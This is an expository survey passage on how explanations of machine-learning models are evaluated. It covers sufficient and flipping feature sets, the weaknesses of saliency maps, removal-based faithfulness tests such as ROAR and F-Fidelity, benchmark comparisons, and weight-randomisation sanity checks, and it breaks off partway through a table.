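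The difference is clearest if one leaves thresholds aside and asks only which features matter. Let x be the input and f(x) the model's prediction. A set of features S is sufficient if

f(u) = f(x) for every input u that has the same values as x on the features in S.

A set C is a flipping set if

f(u) ≠ f(x) for at least one input u that has the same values as x on the features outside C.

A sufficient set or a flipping set is minimal if removing any feature makes it lose that property. Without this condition, the definitions would be of little use, because the set of all features is always sufficient and is also a flipping set unless the model gives everyone the same answer. Logicians call minimal sufficient sets abductive explanations and minimal flipping sets contrastive explanations.

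The rules that Ribeiro and colleagues produce with Anchors are looser than sufficient sets. They can have exceptions, which logic-based tools can look for. They also use ranges instead of exact values, so the rule for an applicant with income 2 and debt 1.5 also covers applicants with other values.

### The duality theorem

The two kinds of set determine each other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every flipping set. The same is true with "sufficient" and "flipping" swapped. They built on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, but the reasoning is short:

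1. Suppose a sufficient set and a flipping set had no feature in common. One could then flip the prediction without touching the sufficient set, which is impossible because the sufficient set guarantees the prediction.
2. Suppose a set T meets every flipping set but is not sufficient. Then some change to the features outside T flips the prediction. Those features form a flipping set that T does not meet, which contradicts the assumption.

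A feature that can change the prediction on its own therefore belongs to every sufficient set. The theorem covers a change to any other prediction, so it does not apply when there are three or more possible predictions and the user wants a particular one.

An example from the paper shows that the theorem is useful as a check. A small decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "skip" for all long items and "read" for short items if the thread is new or the author is known. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, Ignatiev and colleagues give "short and new" as the only minimal sufficient set. If that were right, the theorem implies that changing the thread alone would flip the prediction. It doesn't, because the author is known. They overlooked a second minimal sufficient set, "short and known author". The minimal flipping sets are the length by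 itself and the thread and author together.

### When either feature is enough

Consider a model with two features, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the score

s = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

The prediction is positive when s is at least 0.5. At the input (1, 1), the score is 1. If a stays at 1, the product is zero and s stays at 1 for any value of b, so a alone is sufficient, and the same is true of b. The prediction flips only if both fall, for example to 0.2 each. The only flipping set is therefore {a, b}, which shares a feature with each of the sufficient sets, {a} and {b}, as the theorem requires.

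The slope of s with respect to a is 1 − b, and with respect to b it is 1 − a. Both are zero at (1, 1), so the saliency map is blank. This is called saturation because the score has reached a ceiling, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) does at x = 1. The gradient gives these two features the same value as a feature that the model ignores.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small neural network that behaves in the same way. Removing features one at a time also fails, because the remaining feature keeps the output high. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares the input with a reference input instead of measuring slopes. With zeros as the reference, it attributes half of the output to each of the network's two inputs.

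Integrated gradients also avoid the blank map. At the point (α, α) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for each feature is 1 − α. This falls from 1 to 0 along the line and averages 1/2, so each feature gets an attribution of 1/2.

These equal attributions still don't show whether one feature would have been enough. The score s = ab, with the same threshold, gives a positive prediction at (1, 1) only because both features are high, and lowering either one flips the prediction. The slope for each feature rises from 0 to 1 along the line, so the attributions are again (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to give equal shares to features that play the same role and have the same value. Any method with this property and completeness gives (1/2, 1/2) for both models.

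An attribution of zero can also mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attributes the whole score to x₁ and none to x₂. But if the model predicts "positive" when the minimum is at least 0.5, setting x₂ alone to zero flips the prediction. Shapley values give each feature half the score, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

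### When both features are needed

The loan applicant's case is the opposite of the "either is enough" model, because her debt of 1.5 and income of 2 guarantee a refusal only together, and changing either one can reverse the decision. The lender would approve her with the same debt if her income were 2.25, or with the same income if her debt were 1.41.

| | s = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) at (1, 1) | s = ab at (1, 1) | Loan applicant |
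|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {a} and {b} | {a, b} | {income, debt} |
| Minimal flipping sets | {a, b} | {a} and {b} | {income} and {debt} |
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −3) |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (2, −2.25) |

Both kinds of feature set depend on which inputs count as possible. If nobody could earn more than 2.2, no income would make up for a debt of 1.5. Her debt alone would then be sufficient, and income would no longer appear in either row, even though the lender's formula had not changed.

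In larger models, sufficient sets tend to be much bigger than flipping sets. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) computed minimal sets for 3,755 predictions from 21 data sets. For boosted trees, sufficient sets averaged about nine features and flipping sets about two. For small neural networks, the averages were about 20 and two. At least half of the flipping sets contained only one feature.

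A counterfactual can be valid and still change far more features than necessary. On the same predictions, the method of Wachter and colleagues changed about 20 features on average, while DiCE changed just over two. Someone shown 20 changes could reasonably conclude that all of them are needed to reverse the decision, when one or two would often be enough.

The 2026 paper also combines the two claims in one explanation. Its example model predicts 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), one explanation is that setting x₂ to 1 and keeping x₁ at 1 gives the prediction 1 whatever x₃ is. Such an explanation gives a counterfactual and lists the features that have to stay the same. For boosted trees, these explanations changed an average of two features and held another eight fixed.

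### Necessity and sufficiency scores for LIME and SHAP

Kommiya Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, examined whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest can flip a prediction or fix it. Three of the paper's four authors had created DiCE. They used DiCE and Wachter's method as measuring tools and did not score the counterfactuals themselves. For each feature they asked the tools for between one and eight different counterfactuals per input, and computed

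necessity = share found when only this feature may change
sufficiency = share found when all features may change − share found when this feature must stay fixed.

The word "necessity" fits the duality theorem, since no sufficient set can do without a feature that flips the prediction alone.

The tests used 200 inputs from each of three data sets on income and credit. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50 per cent, and their necessity was often below 30. The other 17 features together had a necessity of almost 100 per cent. Sufficiency was near zero on German-Credit and on the income data. On the third data set, LendingClub, the dominant feature was the loan grade assigned by the company. Changing LIME's top feature alone nearly always flipped the prediction there when only one counterfactual was required, but sufficiency was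 still below 20 per cent when DiCE was used to find counterfactuals.

Kommiya Mothilal and Tan conclude that top-ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. The numbers support this, but they are harder on LIME and SHAP than they should be:

- The loan grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six different counterfactuals. When the researchers asked for eight, its necessity could not exceed 75 per cent.
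- One feature competed with 17 on German-Credit, and the researchers themselves say that the number of features probably affected the result.
- If a typical sufficient set has eight or nine features, hardly any single feature will be sufficient, however well a method ranks them. Low sufficiency is then mostly a fact about the models.
- A failed search counts as evidence of sufficiency. Wachter's method struggled to find several different counterfactuals on LendingClub, which raised the sufficiency scores there.

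Comparing features ranked by the same method avoids some of these problems. Higher-ranked features usually had higher necessity, but on a hospital data set with 222 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about a quarter of cases, this third feature was the severity level a nurse had given the patient on arrival.

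Kommiya Mothilal and Tan also turned counterfactuals into importance scores by counting how often each feature changed. On German-Credit, the two features that DiCE ranked highest for 98 per cent of inputs were 13th and 18th in LIME's average ranking. A toy model shows how such disagreements can arise without an error. It predicts 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and the input is (1, 1). LIME's scores were 0.34 for x₁ and 0.07 for x₂, roughly proportional to the weights. DiCE's were 0.975 and 0.967, because lowering either feature far enough flips the prediction.

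They interpret LIME and SHAP as closer to sufficiency, and counterfactuals as closer to necessity. The 2020 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that the division is less clear. They used a model that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. For each image, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest sets that could flip the prediction, which made up about 5 per cent of all pixels. Of the same number of pixels with the highest SHAP scores, 60 per cent were in this collection, so SHAP also picks up much of what could flip a prediction.

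### Correct explanations that fail the wrong test

For the "either is enough" model, the rule "a is 1, so positive" has no exceptions, but it fails a test that changes a and checks whether the prediction flips, because the necessity of a is zero. For the loan applicant, "approved with a debt of 1.41" is a valid counterfactual, but if a tester holds her debt at 1.5 and draws incomes at random, the lender refuses only 56 per cent of the time, far below 95 per cent, the usual threshold for Anchors.

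Income is an even stranger case, because the applicant's income slightly favours approval, yet raising it would reverse the refusal. If the tester holds income at 2 and varies debt, the lender refuses 29 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for applicants in general.

The theory in Kommiya Mothilal and Tan's paper avoids part of this problem. It uses the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of cause, under which a feature counts as a cause if it decides the outcome for at least one setting of the other features. Feature a qualifies because it decides the outcome when b is 0. But feature a fails the stricter test used in the experiments, which keep the other features at their current values.

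*Necessity* and *sufficiency* also have purely statistical meanings, as *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) explains. In this sense, a rule's sufficiency is its precision, and its necessity is the share of inputs with that prediction that the rule covers. The applicant's rule has perfect precision, but its necessity is only a little over 40 per cent, because the lender also refuses many people whom the rule doesn't cover. Neither number shows what would happen if her debt changed. Research on text models uses "sufficiency" for another score, computed by keeping only some of the words.

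The choice of test also affects explanations language models give of their own answers. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) ranks the three features a model cites in each answer, once by necessity and once by sufficiency. Depending on the model, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 to 0.35 for recommending an advisor and 0.38 to 0.87 for monitoring prompts.

### How readers interpret explanations

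One objection to using separate tests is that readers may take every explanation to show both which features suffice for a prediction and which could change it. If they do, perhaps every explanation should have to pass both tests.

Some evidence suggests that people do read explanations this way. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score. Four thought that SHAP scores showed how changing a feature would change the result. The sample is small, and the study did not include rules, so whether people misread rules in the same way is unknown.

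An explanation could satisfy both readings by naming more features. For the "either is enough" model, the set {a, b} is sufficient for the prediction, and changing its values can flip the prediction. But a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that both values were necessary for the positive prediction.

Giving people more explanations did not reliably help either. When Xuan and colleagues showed the nine participants all the explanations side by side, several thought two of the explanations agreed and took this as proof that their misreading was correct. In a second study with 316 people, a chatbot worked better. It told people why the explanation they were viewing could not answer their question, then offered one that could.

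## Tests that remove or keep features

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if every input that shares those features gets the same prediction. Proving this is rarely practical for a large model, so researchers usually run a weaker test in which they replace some of the features, rerun the model and record how much its score changes. Most of the published evidence on whether saliency maps are faithful comes from these removal tests, and some researchers have used them to compare rules with feature scores.

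### How the scores work

Let s(x) be the model's score for the prediction, such as its probability, and let R be the features that an explanation names. In the notation of Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, two common measures are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the features in R)
sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the features in R).

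High comprehensiveness is good because removing the important features should lower the score. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because the score should not fall much when only those features are kept.

A saliency map ranks all the features instead of naming a few, so testers usually take the k features with the highest values. A deletion curve shows what happens as k grows. The tester removes features from the top of the ranking downwards and plots the score after each step, and a good ranking makes the curve fall early. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking makes it rise early. A common summary of a deletion curve is the area over the perturbation curve,

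AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ (s(x) − s(xₖ)),

where xₖ is the input after k removals, the sum runs from k = 1 to L, and the tester averages the result over all test images.

Infidelity tests the values in the map and not only their order. The tester subtracts a random change I from the input. If φ is the list of values in the map, then φ · I is the fall in the score that the map predicts, and

infidelity = average of (φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))².

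Low infidelity is good.

The two models from the previous section show how these measures behave. In one model, either feature is enough for a score of 1, while the other model needs both. Both models give a score of 1 at the input (1, 1). Removing a feature here means setting it to 0.

| Model | Features named | Sufficiency (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | a | 0 | 0 |
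| Either is enough | a and b | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed | a | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed | a and b | 0 | 1 |

For the "either is enough" model, the rule "a is 1, so positive" has perfect sufficiency but a comprehensiveness of zero, the worst possible score. It scores zero because the other feature is also enough for a positive prediction, not because the rule is wrong. The rule failed the necessity test in the previous section for the same reason.

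The table also shows that an explanation that names every feature gets the top score on both measures. Testers can therefore compare explanations fairly only if they name the same number of features.

Infidelity can rank the same two maps of the same model differently depending on which changes the tester tries. For the "either is enough" model, the gradient at (1, 1) is (0, 0) and integrated gradients give (1/2, 1/2). If the tester removes one feature at a time, the model's output doesn't change, so the gradient has a perfect infidelity of 0 and integrated gradients have 1/4. If the tester removes both features together as often as each one alone, the gradient's infidelity rises to 1/3 and that of integrated gradients falls to 1/6.

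Removal tests also ignore a rule's thresholds. The rule "debt at least 1.42 and income at most 2, so refused" is right about every applicant it covers. If the debt threshold were 1, the rule would be right about only 89 per cent of the applicants it covered. Both versions use debt and income, so a removal test gives them the same score.

A counterfactual contains replacement values. Putting them into the input and rerunning the model is a kind of removal test, which a valid counterfactual passes by definition. Replacing the original values with zero or an average instead would test a different change. For example, the loan applicant would be approved if her debt were 0, but that doesn't show whether a debt of 1.41 is low enough.

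### Inputs unlike the training data

A test that removes a feature must replace it with some other value, and the choice of value affects the result, just as the choice of baseline affects integrated gradients. Setting the loan applicant's debt to zero changes her score by 2.25, but setting it to the average changes her score by only 1.25.

Both values could belong to a real applicant. Images are harder to test this way because few training photographs contain scattered black pixels or large black patches. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) explain that a model's output on such an image is unreliable regardless of the explanation's quality. The score may fall because the image is unlike anything in the training data, which makes a poor map look accurate. In some of their experiments, random maps scored higher than good ones on an ordinary removal test.

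An early fix was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Sara Hooker and colleagues developed in 2018 and 2019. The tester computes a saliency map for every training image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels and trains a new model of the same design on the altered images. Because the new model was trained on images with replaced pixels, a large loss of accuracy suggests that those pixels contained useful information. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular saliency methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Certain methods that combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image did better.

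This was a discouraging result for saliency maps, but ROAR can also fail a correct explanation. The lender in the previous sections decides on debt alone, in a population where having a second credit card matches the decision 98 per cent of the time. A correct map puts all the weight on debt. If the tester removes debt from the records and trains a new model to predict the same decisions, the new model can use the card and still be right 98 per cent of the time. Debt then looks unimportant, so the correct map does badly on the test.

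Another problem is that the shape of the removed area can reveal what was in the image. If a map picks out the exact outline of a bird, the altered image has a bird-shaped hole, which the new model can learn to recognise. A precise map may then appear worse than a vague one. ROAR also produces one score for a whole method, so users can't use it to check whether the map for a particular image is faithful. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, left ROAR out of their study for this reason and because it needs so much computing.

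F-Fidelity, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, avoids retraining for every explanation:

1. The tester fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input. The gaps don't depend on any explanation, so they can't leak one.
2. The tester removes a random selection of the features that the explanation ranks highest, never exceeding the share used in fine-tuning.

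To check the method, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose true order of quality they knew. They took maps from an established method and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of each map with noise, which should make the map worse as the percentage rises. The table gives the correlation between this order and the order that each test produced when it removed the most important pixels. A correlation of −1 is ideal, and a positive correlation means that the test tended to rank the noisier maps as better.

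| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared maps, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM maps, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM maps, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On the Grad-CAM maps for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, ROAR almost exactly reversed the correct order. F-Fidelity did much better, but its correlation was still well short of the ideal of −1. All four tests recovered the order perfectly when they removed the least important pixels instead, so the maps themselves were not the problem. On one set of sensor readings from boilers, removing the least important parts was the harder test. The correlations were 0.22 for ordinary removal, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.86 for F-Fidelity, against an ideal of 1.

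These experiments compare better and worse versions of the same map, which is easier than comparing maps from different methods. F-Fidelity also runs its tests on a copy of the model that has been fine-tuned on inputs with some features removed. This training makes the copy less dependent on some features, so it may rely on different ones from the model the user wanted explained.

The tester still has to decide how many features to remove. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the F-Fidelity score rises until the explanation includes all of the most influential group of features, and eventually falls as the explanation grows further. A tester could use the turning point to estimate how many features the explanation should name. But the proof assumes that the explanation method already ranks the features correctly, and whether it does is usually what the tester wants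 to find out.

### Large comparisons of saliency maps

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, presents LATEC, a 2024 benchmark of 17 saliency methods and 20 quality measures. Eleven of the measures test faithfulness, many of them by removing or replacing features. The researchers used images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (objects represented by points in space), with three data sets and three model designs for each. They produced 326,790 maps and ranked the methods on every measure. The table gives the average rank of some of the methods over the eleven faithfulness measures, where 1 is the best possible.

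| Method | Images (17 methods) | Medical scans (17 methods) | Point clouds (14 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Expected gradients | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 12.8 | not applicable |
| Plain gradient | 10.7 | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

LIME ranked last on images and first on point clouds. Klein and colleagues say it did poorly on images partly because the patches it switches on and off are hard to choose well. They recommend starting with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. That method did well on images and scans, but its average rank of 8.0 on point clouds was slightly worse than the middle rank of 7.5.

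The measures can disagree widely about a method's rank, which the averages don't show. On images, integrated gradients came first on the deletion curve but twelfth on ROAD, another test that removes pixels in order of importance. ROAD fills the gaps with noisy values estimated from neighbouring pixels, so that the gaps stand out less. Klein and colleagues also checked whether the faithfulness measures agreed about a method's rank more than random rankings would. For integrated gradients on images, they did so in only a third of the combinations of data set and model, compared with an average of 44 per cent for all methods. A researcher who reports only one or two measures could therefore make many of these methods look either good or bad.

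Klein and colleagues also tried SmoothGrad and a related method of combining noisy maps but, unlike Hooker and colleagues, found no substantial gain in faithfulness. LATEC compares its 17 methods only with one another, so it can't show whether ordinary saliency maps beat a random ranking.

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to produce saliency maps that score well on faithfulness measures. They used maps from existing methods as examples, discarding near-duplicates and maps that fell below a threshold on any of ten such measures. The network first learned to imitate the remaining maps. It then learned to make the total importance of a group of features match the effect of removing that group. After training, it produces a map from the input alone, without access to the model being explained.

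Guo and colleagues tested the network on 12 tasks involving images, text and tables, and ranked it against existing methods on the same ten measures. It had the best or joint best average rank on every task, between 1.8 and 4.4. On the image tasks, integrated gradients averaged between 4.8 and 7.8, and the plain gradient between 10.6 and 13.2. The plain gradient ranked better on text and tables, averaging between 2.8 and 5.9, but fewer methods were compared on those tasks.

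The result shows that a network can learn to do well on removal tests. It is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, because Guo and colleagues used the same ten measures to choose the training examples and to produce the final ranking. LIME was also a weak competitor, because they gave it only ten altered copies of the input for each explanation, while other researchers commonly use hundreds or thousands.

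### Rules beside feature scores

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, ran the same removal test on Anchors, LIME and SHAP. They explained how three detectors classified 305 short answers as written by a person or by ChatGPT. For LIME and SHAP, they masked the words with the highest scores. The words in a rule aren't ranked, so for Anchors they masked them in random order. They measured how much the detectors' accuracy changed after they masked ten words.

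When a detector was right at first, masking the words that a good explanation identifies as important should make accuracy fall steeply. Accuracy fell by 50.4 per cent for SHAP, 46.9 per cent for LIME and 28.3 per cent for Anchors. Masking ten random words lowered it by 51.2 per cent, so by this measure none of the methods found words that mattered more than random ones.

A likely reason is that the gaps affect the detectors. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that missing words might be a useful clue to whether a person wrote a text. A detector's output may then change because words are missing, regardless of which ones. Black patches in images cause the same problem, but here the random baseline reveals it.

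The figure for Anchors is also low because the words of an anchor can be enough for the prediction without being the only ones that support it. Removing them may therefore not change the prediction, just as removing a may not in the "either is enough" model. Schoenegger and colleagues recognise this and say that nobody should expect Anchors to cause the largest change. Anchors are also often short, and with a three-word rule the tester can remove only three words.

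A test suited to Anchors would keep the words in the rule, change the other words and count how often the prediction stays the same. None of the five automated tests in the study does this. The rules were also weaker than usual. The search was very slow on these detectors, so Schoenegger and colleagues accepted a precision of 0.75 instead of the usual 0.95 and limited the number of samples for each candidate rule.

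Where a detector had been wrong at first, masking the words that caused the error should raise its accuracy. Anchors did best here, with a gain of 100 per cent, compared with 75.1 for random words, 62.3 for SHAP and 57.3 for LIME. But there were only 105 such cases, and Anchors came last on the 810 cases where the detector had been right. Together, these results don't show much about whether Anchors is reliable.

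In another test, which removed no features, Schoenegger and colleagues mixed sentences from human and machine texts and checked whether the words an explanation picked came from the kind of text the detector named. For LIME and SHAP they checked only the top-ranked word, and for Anchors they took the share of the rule's words that came from the right kind. SHAP scored 0.692, Anchors 0.589, a baseline of random scores 0.565, and LIME 0.546. Anchors' small lead over the baseline was statistically significant. This test treats rules more fairly, but it assumes that a detector relies on the sentences that truly belong to the class it predicts.

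Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, concluded that explanations based on feature scores have higher fidelity than those based on rules, contrary to the common belief that rules are more reliable. They trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most common words. The explanations they compared were simple surrogate models fitted to the whole classifier, and they measured how often each surrogate agreed with it.

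| Surrogate | What the reader gets | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | a weight for each word | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Naive Bayes | a weight for each word | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Decision tree | 20 rules | 0.76 to 0.88 |
| BRCG | one or two short rules | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| Random explanations | – | 0.50 to 0.53 |

Fidelity is a suitable test for all four surrogates because each predicts an answer for every review. But the choice of classifier gave the weights an advantage. Cesarini and colleagues explained a linear support vector classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and compares the total with a threshold. Logistic regression decides the same way, so it could copy the classifier almost exactly, while a tree with 20 rules has to approximate a sum over thousands of words. They had also trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted model, both built from decision trees, but explained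 only the linear classifier because it was the most accurate. A classifier made of trees would have been a harder test for the weights and probably an easier one for the rules.

The finding doesn't extend to the local methods, because Anchors, LIME and SHAP received no fidelity score. For Anchors, the researchers measured how many reviews a rule covered and how often it was correct, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.65. Their written definition of correctness divides by all the reviews, but they can't have calculated it that way, because the rules with a correctness of 0.65 covered only 7 per cent of reviews on average. Presumably they divided by only the reviews that a rule covered. If so, the measure resembles precision, which suits Anchors, and the results are far below the method's usual target of 0.95.

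The test for LIME and SHAP changed groups of words and correlated the effect on the classifier with each group's total importance. LIME's correlation was above 0.9 with vocabularies of 100 or more words but about zero with ten. SHAP's was −0.10 with 100 words and 0.78 with 1,000. With ten words, random importance scores had a correlation of −0.82 when it should have been near zero, so the small vocabularies are a poor basis for any conclusion. LIME's correlation of 0.9 and Anchors' correctness of 0.65 measure different things, so comparing them can't show which explanation is more faithful.

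Cesarini and colleagues left out counterfactuals because researchers evaluate them with different measures. Neither their study nor that of Schoenegger and colleagues includes gradient maps, and the removal benchmarks for gradient maps don't include rules. These studies therefore don't directly compare gradient maps, counterfactuals and rules.

### When the tests disagree

Tomsett and colleagues studied the removal tests themselves, with methods psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used four saliency methods to make maps for all 10,000 test images. They also included an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the network.

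When the researchers removed the most important pixels first, either gradient × input or SHAP did best, depending on whether they replaced the pixels with the average colour or with random colours. Removing the least important pixels first nearly reversed the ranking. The edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition then did best and gradient × input came last, even though this is a test of faithfulness and the edge detector ignores the model.

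Tomsett and colleagues suggest that an edge detector does well on this test because of a property of photographs, not because it reveals anything about the network. An edge detector gives the lowest values to large areas of even colour, such as sky. Replacing those pixels with the average colour removes little that helps the network recognise the object, so the score drops little.

The rankings also changed from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the methods rank the same on every image and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. The method with the best average may therefore not give the most faithful map for the next image. Tomsett and colleagues warn that these figures come from a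 single network and show only that such tests can be unreliable.

Part of the disagreement would remain even if every measurement were perfect. Shanklin and colleagues describe a small model with four on-off features, which gives a score of 20 when all four are on. Switching off features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three maps of this model by calculating sufficiency and comprehensiveness from each map's two highest-ranked features.

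| Map | Values for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different map scores best on each measure, and any two of the measures put some pair of maps in opposite orders. Map A exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two features, 1 and 2, produce a score of only 1 when the others are off, which gives it the worst sufficiency. Removing feature 3 or 4 alone barely changes the score, but removing both lowers it by 19. The model is ordinary in that switching a feature on never lowers its score. The result doesn't depend on unfamiliar inputs or random sampling, so better experiments wouldn't make the measures agree.

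Guo and colleagues derive DeepFaith's training target by assuming that there is a map that is the best possible on all ten of their measures. The same model has no such map. In such a map, the total importance of any group of features would have to increase with the effect of removing that group. Going by single removals, feature 1 needs a higher value than feature 3, and feature 2 a higher value than feature 4, so features 1 and 2 together need a larger total than features 3 and 4. But removing 1 and 2 lowers the score by 14, while removing 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, so features 3 and 4 would also need the larger total.

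Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone decides what the explanation is supposed to mean. A list of important features can mean that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. Rules and counterfactuals are already definite claims about the model, so it is easier to choose a suitable test for them, but this doesn't make them more likely to pass.

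Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test for feature scores has to be justified by the setting in which people use the explanation. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to refused applicants to tell them the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values that compare the applicant with an approved reference applicant. Since the notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, Shanklin and colleagues think the reference should be close to the approval threshold.

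They find it harder to say how a notice should treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the credit history and the credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the record of credit use contained an error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

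Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case. It would fail when either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, because correcting only one would leave the penalty in place. The notice would then omit both, although together they are the whole reason for the penalty.

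## Whether the explanation depends on what the model has learned

An edge detector that ignores the network scored as well as the best saliency methods in one of Tomsett and colleagues' removal tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that would detect such a method. They replace the network's learned weights with random values and check whether the saliency maps change.

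### Replacing the weights

The main version of the test, the parameter-randomisation test, works from the network's output back to its input:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until no trained weights remain.

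Another version of the test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation in several ways. Rank correlation compares how two maps order the pixels, with or without the signs of their values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch. If similarity stays high throughout, the map can't depend much on what the network learned.

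Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on a large photograph classifier and on small networks that recognise digits and clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, so it failed. The method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

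Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random. These methods multiply something like a slope by the pixel's value, so the image stays visible whatever the slopes are. But the signs of the pixel scores became random almost at once, and the rank correlation computed with signs fell to zero. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on whether the tester keeps the signs. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, made this point in the method's defence.

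Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the prediction, and someone could easily mistake that map for a sensible explanation.

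### Why some maps ignore the last layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same failure in a family of methods that includes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and deep Taylor decomposition. Like guided backpropagation, these methods work back from the class score to the pixels, but they follow their own rules instead of computing the gradient. A common rule passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix whose columns all point in the same direction.

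For example, suppose a small network has two classes and two units in each layer. Each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other unit in that layer.

| Layers passed | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
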